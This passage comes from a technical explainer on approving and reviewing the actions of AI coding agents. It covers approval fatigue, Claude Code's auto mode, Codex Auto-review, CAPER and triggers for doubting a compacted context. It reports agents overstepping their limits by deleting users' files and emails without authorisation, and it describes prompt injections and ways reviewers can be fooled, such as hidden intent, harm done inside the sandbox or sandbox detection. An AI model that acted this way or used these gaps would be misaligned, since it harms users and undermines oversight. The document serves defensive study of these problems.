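Listing the harmless actions and reviewing everything else is usually safer than listing the dangerous ones, because a dangerous command can take many forms. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the model tried to overwrite `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and accidentally wiped the whole folder. A list of forbidden commands could easily miss a deletion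 whose target is hidden in a variable. The deletions happened outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. A sandbox that allowed changes only to the project folder would probably have prevented them.

Sandboxes have limits too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concluded from a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models. Fixed rules also can't determine whether a user wanted particular files deleted. Rules work well for identifying actions that need a careful decision, but a person or a model still has to make that decision.

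### Approval fatigue

Coding agents originally left it to the user to decide which actions were high-stakes, asking for approval before almost every command. But people who have to approve things constantly stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%.

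Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Planting a dangerous command is a better test. Anthropic tried this with 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%), while auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

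The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may do better with their own files. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, the gap is very large. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve would have caught 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, which is too small a gain to justify interrupting someone all day.

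The testers' judgment also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Like the tired radiologists in the research on learning to defer, people who approve commands are more or less reliable depending on what they have already reviewed.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch off the checks. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules to let some shell commands run unprompted, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. OpenAI had a similar problem with its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that a sizable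 minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with the word "python".

People seem to give more attention to questions that are less frequent and more substantial. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste more than caution, but the difference suggests that a person's approval means more when the system rarely asks for it.

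### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each action. It is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. When Anthropic introduced the design, it sorted actions into three tiers:

1. **Harmless tools and the user's own rules.** Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither does anything that a user's narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules that would permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command.
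2. **Edits inside the project.** These also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, external tools, helper agents and changes to files outside the project go to the classifier.

The tiers roughly follow the four tests. Actions in the first tier mostly change nothing, and those in the second are easy to undo. An action in the third could fail any of the tests.

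The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. An action that passes runs immediately. If the verdict is to block, the classifier reads the same input again and reasons step by step before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

In both stages, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the results of those actions or anything else the agent wrote. Leaving out the agent's text prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action. Anthropic has since also given the classifier the project's standing instructions, which the agent reads too.

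Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | False refusals, real actions | Misses, real dangerous actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first has blocked, so it can correct false refusals but can't catch dangerous actions that the first missed. It can also add misses by releasing dangerous actions that the first caught. Per 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage blocks 850 and the second releases all but 40 of them. Among the 52 dangerous actions, the second stage releases about five that the first had blocked. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages combined could be from about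 9% to 30%.

This is probably a good tradeoff for everyday coding, but it is much less attractive for high-stakes actions. However, sending everything the first stage blocks to a person would mean 850 needless prompts per 10,000 actions, and approval fatigue would return.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Past approvals had a similar effect on the models that Yao and colleagues tested. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

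A system can avoid misreading consent to the worst actions by blocking them whatever the user has asked for. Auto mode now has "hard deny" rules that do this, and the built-in one covers sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier still has to recognise that a rule applies.

The newer results from August 2026 come from different tests, so they don't show whether the 17% has improved. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands planted for the paid testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic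 had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

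When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex separates actions mainly by where they take effect. By default, the agent works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands without network access. It must request approval for anything else. With Auto-review, introduced in April 2026, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

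Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where they ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have required 720 prompts instead of three, and a user might read each prompt properly when there are only three.

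The reviewer gets more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it usually gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant actions and their results, and the exact request. It doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

OpenAI measured recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer denies:

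- **Overeager actions: 90.3%.** These synthetic cases involved unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations.
- **Prompt injection: 99.3%.** Here, planted text tries to make the agent run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload files. Recall fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, but Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed those cases because they weren't serious enough.
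- **MonitoringBench, hard version: 96.1%.** A single denial anywhere in a run was enough to count as catching it.

The first figure implies a miss rate of 9.7%, compared with 17% for auto mode. These rates don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions, where users say vague things that can pass for consent.

The reviewer also approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample that users had approved, so it rarely blocks actions that users would allow. This figure is weaker evidence of safety, because people approve almost everything and some of the approvals the reviewer matched may have been mistakes.

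In a later test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs compared the products directly by making 720 prompt injection attempts in July 2026. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Anthropic reports that only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without a reviewer, so Claude's result is mostly due to the models rather than the reviewer. Without a reviewer, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version soon afterwards, so the result may be out of date.

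Auto-review handles consent more strictly than auto mode did in the misses described above. If the user overrules a denial, the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, so approving one deletion doesn't authorize the next. The retry still goes through the reviewer. Codex also interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews in the same turn.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the system's limits. OpenAI's own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. A model deliberately hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed. Honest mistakes inside the sandbox go unreviewed too, so an agent allowed to edit a project folder could accidentally ruin the only copy of a file there.

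### Judging a command by its effects

Auto mode and Auto-review usually decide before a command's effects are certain. The command's text often makes them clear enough, but not always. For example, `make clean && make` runs whatever instructions a project's Makefile contains, so it might delete temporary build files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called CAPER (Consequence-Aware Permission) that runs the command first and then judges what happened:

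1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment that holds the task's files.
2. It runs the command there with the network disabled, records what the command does and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
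4. A separate model reads the user's task, the history, the command and the report, and then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The report matters because the raw record is too long to be useful. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record. In one case, a script named `check-deps.py` read a credentials file and tried to connect to outside servers. Neither the request nor the command indicated this, but the report showed both steps, and CAPER blocked the script.

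Wu and colleagues used two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 legitimate coding requests that can lead to harm if the agent isn't careful. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is a false refusal.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
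|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (fixed rules, then a model) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| YoloFS (agent reviews changes afterwards) | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
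| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison with auto mode is CAPER inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same reviewing model. That model was GPT-5.6 Luna rather than the Claude model Anthropic uses, so the deployed version of auto mode might score differently. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring, which had counted some harmless commands as harmful. Under the original scoring, CAPER's harm rate was 9.0%, which was still the lowest.

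On YoloFS-Ext, auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of the safe twins. Like Mohammadi's judge, it couldn't distinguish the two cases because its input was the same in both. CAPER blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the matching commands in the safe twins.

Showing the reviewer more of the conversation was a poor substitute for showing it the command's effects. When the reviewer saw only the command, harm still occurred in 44.1% of the dangerous tasks, and the reviewer blocked 52.0% of the safe twins. Showing it the full conversation reduced harm to 17.6% but increased the share of twins blocked to 61.8%. Having a model predict the effects from the project's files reduced harm further, to 3.9%, but the reviewer blocked no fewer twins because it still couldn't be sure what the command would do.

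With only the command and the effects report, harm fell to 1.0% and no twins were blocked, a better result than CAPER achieved when it also had the full conversation. But the user never wanted the hidden harm in these tasks. In real work, the same deletion can be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for, and a reviewer needs to see the user's request to know which.

The YoloFS result suggests that the check shouldn't be left to the agent. YoloFS shows the agent what changed after each command and lets it undo the changes. Harm occurred in 3 of the 66 runs where the agent undid something and in 33 of the 36 where it didn't. Undoing changes also can't take back a credential that has already been sent.

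CAPER would probably not prevent most of auto mode's known misses. In those cases, the classifier usually recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent, and a report of an action's effects doesn't show whether the user agreed to them. SABER's data-destruction tasks, where the harm is often deleting something the user wanted to keep, give some support for this. CAPER left harm in 14.3% of those cases and auto mode in 13.0%.

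On SABER, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with CAPER (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%), mainly because it declined or paused more often. The trial run adds only about half a second to an allowed command.

The method also works only for effects that CAPER can contain and reverse. Yue's emails were on a remote server, so CAPER could not have rehearsed their deletion without a simulated mail service. A tool might also behave differently on a later run, or detect the sandbox and wait until it is outside to act. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the system, and they recommend human review alongside it for high-stakes actions.

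### Routing on stakes alone

Auto mode and Auto-review select actions for review based on the type of action and where it takes effect. Neither checks whether the agent's context is sound, so an agent five minutes into a job gets the same treatment as one that has worked all day and been through three compactions.

This is a reasonable default for high-stakes actions, since the agent shouldn't be the only judge of them anyway. It works less well for the small actions that skip review. An agent that has lost part of its instructions can make hundreds of edits inside a project, each easy to reverse at first but much harder to undo once later work depends on it.

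When compaction removes "wait until I approve" from the agent's context, it can also remove it from the input to auto mode's classifier, which reviews the agent's actions. The classifier might still block a bulk deletion under its general rules, but its input would no longer show that the user had forbidden this one.

Claude Code reacts to conversation length in one narrow case. Anthropic says the program denies network requests from the sandbox when the conversation is too long for the classifier's context window, and checks again once compaction has shortened what the classifier reads. This avoids giving the classifier more input than it can fit, but it doesn't show whether the shortened version still contains the information the classifier needs.

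The rule that stops an agent after repeated denials is the closest either system comes to detecting confusion. Several blocks in a row could mean that the agent has lost track of its task, although Anthropic says they usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure. A confused agent would also have to propose several dangerous actions before the rule stopped it, and in an inbox like Yue's, a single approved one could do the damage.

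## Deciding when to doubt the context

A system needs a trigger to catch a bad context before it leads to a bad decision. The trigger is a rule for when the context is doubtful enough to justify refreshing it or using another evaluator.

A trigger is a classifier, so it has two rates to measure. The detection rate is the share of unreliable contexts that set it off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound contexts that also set it off. A context counts as unreliable if the evaluator makes clearly more errors in it than on the same cases in a clean context.

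Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them in unreliable contexts. A trigger that fires on 80% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950 will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its alarms are false. That is fine if an alarm only leads to a short automatic check, but approval fatigue comes back if every alarm interrupts a person.

False alarms can also make results worse. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) compared paired runs of the same tasks and found that letting an agent look at its environment again rescued some tasks and harmed others. A policy that chose when the agent should look again raised the success rate by 3 percentage points over 300 runs, with the largest gain where the agent's information was most out of date.

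The triggers below are in rough order of cost. Each suits some faults and misses others.

| Trigger | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Rising risk that the evaluator overlooks something | An instruction lost from a short context, or bias from one earlier score |
| Event | A situation in which a known fault often occurs | Whether the fault has actually occurred |
| Probe with a known answer | Lost or outdated instructions | Bias towards the evaluator's own work or an earlier verdict |
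| Disagreement with a fresh rerun | Bias caused by the conversation | Errors that both runs share |
| Learned predictor | Kinds of case the judge tends to get wrong | Missing information that leaves no sign in the input |

### Length limits

A program can count tokens at almost no cost, but it needs a limit to compare the count with. Published limits don't transfer well, because the length at which a model becomes unreliable depends on the model and the work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends a local test:

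1. Collect tasks that resemble the real work, and note what information each one needs.
2. Run each task with only that information, then add realistic extra material, such as neighbouring files and old discussion, to reach several greater lengths.
3. Keep the model, prompts and tools the same, and repeat every run to separate the effect of length from chance.
4. Record whether the model found the information separately from whether its answer was right.
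5. For each task, find the length at which results clearly get worse.

Jarmak's rule is to restart or consolidate the context at 60% of the shortest length at which the weakest required task degrades:

limit = 0.6 × min(*L*₁, *L*₂, …),

where each *L* is the length at which one required task gets materially worse. Suppose an evaluator finds old messages reliably up to 400,000 tokens, keeps track of changed files up to 250,000 and keeps track of permissions up to 150,000. The limit is 90,000 tokens, because the evaluator needs all three abilities and permissions fail first. A test of retrieval alone would have suggested 240,000.

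Jarmak offers the 60% figure as a personal starting point, not an experimental result, and the exact percentage matters less than the local test. Some margin is sensible because token estimates are imprecise, tasks vary and the context keeps growing between checks. Jarmak suggests a larger margin where failure would be serious and hard to detect.

Context limits vary widely between systems. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), coding agents typically compact when they reach a threshold such as 95% of the allowed context. This prevents overflow, but the evaluator may have become unreliable long before then. *MatClaw* (2026) describes a materials research agent whose developers set a limit of 200,000 tokens for models advertised as handling a million, based partly on their own retrieval tests.

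A compaction threshold can also be too high to have any effect. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model worked on 25 long tasks, twice each, with a context window of 56,320 tokens. A threshold of 24,000 tokens triggered compaction in 20 of the 50 sessions and improved results. A threshold of 48,000 triggered it in only 4 and made no difference, because most sessions ran out of space during a single long stretch of reasoning before they reached the threshold.

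The number of steps may also be a better measure than context length. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models tasks with up to 32 dependent steps and compared the full conversation history with a shortened one. Success fell as steps increased, and faster with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline. The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the shortened history may have left out something they needed. The results are therefore better evidence against careless trimming than against length limits, but they suggest counting steps as well as tokens.

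Restarting on a fixed schedule is simpler still. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent that ran for tens of hours became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops, even though its software compacted the context. Restarting the session every hour helped. A schedule works without anyone diagnosing a problem, but it will interrupt sound work, and a problem that starts five minutes after a restart will last until the next one.

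### Events that should raise doubt

Some faults follow recognisable events, so a program can watch for the event and doesn't have to find the fault.

**A recent compaction** is a reason to doubt the context. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduced a version of Yue's case, in which a gpt-oss-120b agent reviewed an inbox with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Its software compacted the context after 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion. The test used 20 random seeds and five wordings of that message. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but it made unauthorised deletions afterwards in 30% of them.

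In this test, doubting every compacted context would have caught all the unauthorised deletions. It would also have raised an alarm in the 70% of sessions where the agent deleted nothing, though some of those agents may also have lost the instruction without going on to delete anything. It therefore makes sense to run a further check after a compaction, but not to call a person every time.

Untrusted content, such as emails and web pages, can contain prompt injections. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, an agent should not act autonomously if it needs to be able to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally, all without starting a new session in a fresh context window. A person or another reliable check has to supervise such an agent.

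A program can apply this rule by marking the context as soon as the agent reads anything from outside. The mark doesn't show whether the text contained an attack. An email agent meets all three conditions once it opens a stranger's message, so Yue's agent needed supervision almost from the start under this rule. For agents like that, the trigger should apply only to high-stakes actions, or it will fire constantly.

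**An earlier verdict on the same item.** Kapetanovic and colleagues list several ways an old score can reach a judge: as a tag on a revised item, a label from an earlier stage, or the result of an earlier round of self-evaluation. A program can easily find these scores in labelled fields but may miss one in ordinary prose, such as "this looked fine last time".

Earlier items can influence a judge even when it isn't shown their verdicts. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that models score a document lower if they have just judged highly relevant ones. A program can handle this by treating any long run of judgments in one conversation as doubtful.

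The same approach works for self-review. A program can detect from the structure of the conversation whether the evaluator proposed the action in its own earlier turn, in which case it may judge the action leniently.

**Repeated failures.** A failed attempt leaves its mistaken reasoning in the context, where it can mislead the next attempt. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this with two probabilities: *p*₀, the chance of success in a clean context, and *p*₁, the chance after a failure has contaminated it. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

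clean restarts: 1 − (1 − *p*₀)^*K*

retries in the same context: 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)^(*K* − 1)

For the coding benchmark SWE-bench, the paper uses *p*₀ = 0.761 and *p*₁ = 0.113. With these values and three attempts, clean restarts succeed 98.6% of the time and retries in the same context succeed 81.2% of the time, so restarting solves about 21% more tasks.

The formula is probably too optimistic because it gives each clean restart the same 76.1% chance of success. A task that has already failed once is likely to be harder than average, and a clean context won't make it easier. Two or three failures are still an easy signal to check, and Claude Code and Codex already stop after repeated denials.

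An agent that takes more turns may have lost part of its context, or it may be doing useful extra work. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use a terminal, describes a period when 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed and only a fragment of the history survived. The agents repeated work they had finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. Jarmak suggests more specific signs of a confused agent, such as proposing something the user has already rejected or explaining a failure with an assumption the user has since corrected.

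### Probes with known answers

A probe is a question to which the system already has the answer in a trusted record. Before a bulk deletion, a program could ask an email agent three:

- **Constraint:** What must you not do without permission?
- **Target:** Which messages will this action affect?
- **Approval:** Has the user approved this action, and in which message?

The program compares the replies with the user's original messages and the actual command. It should ask the questions in a temporary copy of the context and then discard the copy, so that they don't influence the work. The questions mustn't contain the answers. For example, "Do you remember that you have to wait for approval?" reveals the rule to the agent, much as Yue's question did. Some questions should have "no" or "none" as the right answer, because otherwise an evaluator that always claims to have approval would pass.

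Probes should concentrate on what compaction tends to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept about 81% of them overall, but the losses were very uneven:

| Type of constraint | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An agent can often infer from its files what it was building, but not that the user told it to leave a folder alone. So an agent that has forgotten a prohibition will usually still describe its task correctly, and asking about its goal wouldn't reveal the problem.

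A context that passes the probe once can still lose facts in a later compaction. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) followed ten facts through repeated compactions. After the facts had been lost, a search by the agent accidentally brought them back into the context. The next two summaries contained all ten, but one compaction later they were gone again. This is a single incident, but running the probe after every compaction takes very little effort.

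A correct reply also shows only that the evaluator can recall a rule when asked, and it may not apply the rule unprompted. In 199 of Jarmak's own records of agent runs, one instruction from the system prompt was still in the context twenty turns later but never appeared in 1,705 blocks of visible reasoning. Visible reasoning is incomplete, so the instruction may have had some influence.

Testing whether an evaluator remembers its instructions won't reveal whether it is biased. It can correctly state the constraint, the target and the approval and still rate its own faulty patch too highly.

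A tester could plant an action known to be bad and see whether the evaluator rejects it. This works for some biases, such as drift after many earlier verdicts. It is less reliable for detecting leniency towards the evaluator's own work, because in *Self-Attribution Bias* that leniency mostly disappeared when the code came from another model.

### Well-formed output from poor evidence

Many automated systems already check whether a model's output has the right format, for instance whether it contains every required field. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) shows why passing such a check does not mean that all is well.

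Rahman took 60 cases based on consumer complaints to a US financial regulator and prepared four versions of the evidence in each. One was clean, one compressed so that details disappeared, one had parts missing and one contained conflicting information. The model GLM-5.2 handled every version in three stages: it made a decision, audited the evidence and decision, and then tried to resolve any problem in an escalation stage. These are the results for the decision stage:

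| Evidence | Well-formed output | Successful output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 51% |
| Compressed | 85% | 0% |
| Parts missing | 58% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 0% |

The audit and escalation stages followed the same pattern. With every kind of damaged evidence, the share of well-formed output rose and success fell to zero, although the rise was within the margin of error when parts of the evidence were missing.

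At the decision stage, a trigger based on format errors would have fired on 49% of the clean cases here and only 15% of the compressed ones, the opposite of what it should do. Format errors can still be informative elsewhere. In Mittal's tests, output that the program couldn't read affected 21% of runs and became more common as tasks got longer. A format error is therefore a reason to check the context more closely, but correctly formatted output doesn't show that the context is reliable.

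An output counted as successful if it was well formed and the model had filled in a field marking the judgment as valid. No person checked whether the decisions were wrong. In effect, the zeros show that the model kept marking its judgments as invalid, in outputs that a format-only check would have accepted.

The audit stage flagged damage in all 141 of its well-formed outputs on damaged evidence, although six of them also carried a marker for false assurance. The escalation stage then recovered the missing details in none of its 112 outputs, probably because both stages worked from the same damaged version of the case. Detecting damage is useful only if it leads to a better source of information, not just to another evaluator with the same poor evidence.

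### Disagreement with a fresh rerun

A test that takes more compute is to put the question to the model twice, once in the working context and once in a fresh one containing only the case and the rules. If the verdicts differ, something in the working context may have changed the answer. This can reveal leniency towards the model's own work, drift after earlier verdicts and anchoring on an old score, which a factual probe misses. The same model can do the rerun, as long as the fresh context leaves out the suspected cause.

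Two runs of the same model can give different answers by chance, so the system needs a baseline. If two fresh runs disagree on 6% of cases and the working context disagrees with a fresh run on 7%, there is little reason for concern, but a rate of 20% would be concerning. On a single close call, one disagreement is weak evidence, and several reruns give stronger evidence.

If a trustworthy fresh verdict is available, the system might as well use it, so reruns are most useful as spot checks on the lower-stakes decisions that the continuing evaluator normally makes alone. If the fresh and continuing evaluators repeatedly disagree on a small sample, that casts doubt on the rest of the decisions from that context.

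Agreement between the two runs is less informative than disagreement, because both will make the same mistake if they lack the same instruction or the model has the same blind spot each time. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied this problem in panels of 5 to 17 judges. Judges may share training data and preferences, which can make a whole panel confidently wrong.

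Their method, SCUR, therefore looks at more than the votes. It combines three signals, none of which requires correct answers for training:

- **Uncertainty:** how close the panel as a whole is to an even split.
- **Mismatch:** how far each judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' responses would predict.
- **Sensitivity:** how much verdicts tend to move after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of two answers.

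SCUR converts each signal into a percentile *z* between 0 and 1 and calculates

risk = 1 − [(1 − *z*_U)(1 − *z*_C)(1 − *z*_S)]^(1/3),

so one very unusual signal can raise the risk considerably even if the others look normal. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the panel's majority was wrong 23% of the time overall but only 6.2% of the time in the half that SCUR rated safest. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, the error rate was 34% overall and 19.5% in the safest half.

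SCUR is useful for sorting cases but too weak to establish that any single verdict is right. Its AUROC for separating wrong verdicts from right ones ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across five benchmarks, and it beat the best simple alternative by at most 0.03. Ba and colleagues tested changes in answer order and instructions, but they did not test damaged working contexts. A team could adapt the idea to those by removing earlier turns and measuring how much the verdict changes.

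### Learned predictors of judge reliability

If a team has enough judgments with verified answers, it can train a model to predict when a judge will be wrong. Two recent systems do this using very different information.

Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, use the judge's hidden activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing text. Training works as follows:

1. Run the judge on cases with verified answers and save its activations just before it gives each verdict.
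2. Group the cases by the verdict the judge gave, and separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones within each group.
3. In each group, subtract the average activation for wrong verdicts from the average for right ones. The result is a direction that points towards correctness.
4. For a new case, measure how closely the judge's activation lines up with the direction for its verdict.

In symbols, for a verdict *c* and activations *h*,

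*v*_c = mean(*h* | verdict *c*, right) − mean(*h* | verdict *c*, wrong),

and the score is the cosine similarity between the new activation and *v*_c. The grouping prevents a confusion. If a judge is usually right when it answers "safe" and usually wrong when it answers "critical", a single direction for all cases might mostly capture the difference between the two answers. On a private auditing task, grouping raised the AUROC of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.671 to 0.812.

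Xu and colleagues compared VERA with the judge's stated confidence and with the probability it assigned to its verdict. These are the AUROC figures for judges with no training on the task:

| Task and judge | Stated confidence | Model probability | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditing, Qwen3-8B | 0.649 | 0.593 | 0.812 |
| Private auditing, Qwen3-14B | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.831 |
| MT-Bench preferences, Qwen3-8B | 0.572 | 0.636 | 0.710 |
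| MT-Bench preferences, Qwen3-14B | 0.595 | 0.710 | 0.744 |

After the judges were fine-tuned for the task, VERA lost most of its advantage over model probability, and the two differed by at most 0.014. VERA is therefore most useful for a judge without task training. The team also needs to be able to read the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

Xu and colleagues also used the scores to decide which cases to emphasise when retraining the judges. On LLMBar, which tests how well judges can tell whether answers follow instructions, the larger judge's accuracy rose to 70.2%, compared with 57.1% for the best alternative training method. On another benchmark, the smaller judge gained 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs. Both judges lost accuracy on safety questions in a further test.

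Jury-on-Demand, introduced in *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), predicts a judge's reliability from the text under review, using features such as length, reading difficulty and topic. It needs no access to a model's internals. Li and colleagues trained a separate XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, for each judge, task and quality measure. For training, they labelled a judge's score "good" if it fell within a set distance of a human expert's score, and "bad" otherwise.

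For each new text, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability from a pool of ten and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. Li and colleagues measured agreement with human rankings by Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 no association. The system scored 0.68 when judging whether answers were grounded in their sources, compared with 0.65 for the best fixed weighting, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten.

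A system could also use the predictions to decide when to send a case to a person, because when the jury's final score was poor, even its top judges usually had lower predicted reliability. Accuracy fell on longer answers, partly because more of them were moderately ungrounded and harder to grade. The predictors transferred only partly to new subject areas, so a team would need human-scored examples from its own work.

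Neither Jury-on-Demand nor VERA was trained to recognise a damaged context. Jury-on-Demand doesn't use the judge's conversation history, though a team could add features such as the number of recent compactions. VERA might detect some effects of a damaged context in the activations, but nobody has shown that it does. Like Mohammadi's judge, neither system can tell two cases apart if its input lacks the fact that separates them.

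### Why the evaluator shouldn't clear itself

The damage that makes an evaluator's verdicts unreliable can also affect its answer when it is asked whether it still trusts its context. Asking is the easiest trigger to use, but it may not reveal the problem. *The Severance Problem* (2026) describes a "double unawareness", in which a model lacks a fact about a user and doesn't know there is such a fact to look for. The paper is about users' personal circumstances, but an evaluator that has lost an instruction in compaction is in the same position.

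Models can be wrong about even simple properties of their context. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models to estimate how long their context was. In longer contexts they tended to repeat the same few values, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet usually guessed too low. Telling them the token count helped, which is a good reason to have a program count the tokens. Models are also often overconfident about their own answers.

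There are still good reasons to let a model suggest when to tidy its context, though they don't show that it can tell when it has lost a rule. *CTXAgent* (2026) points out that only the model knows when it has finished a task and no longer needs the files it read. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises fixed token limits and regular schedules for ignoring the state of the work.

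A sensible compromise is for the system to check what the user approved whenever the evaluator reports being unsure, but to keep applying the other triggers even when it reports that everything is fine. Jarmak recommends something similar for restarts, where the failing agent may draft the new specification but a process outside it decides what to keep.

### Combining triggers into a written rule

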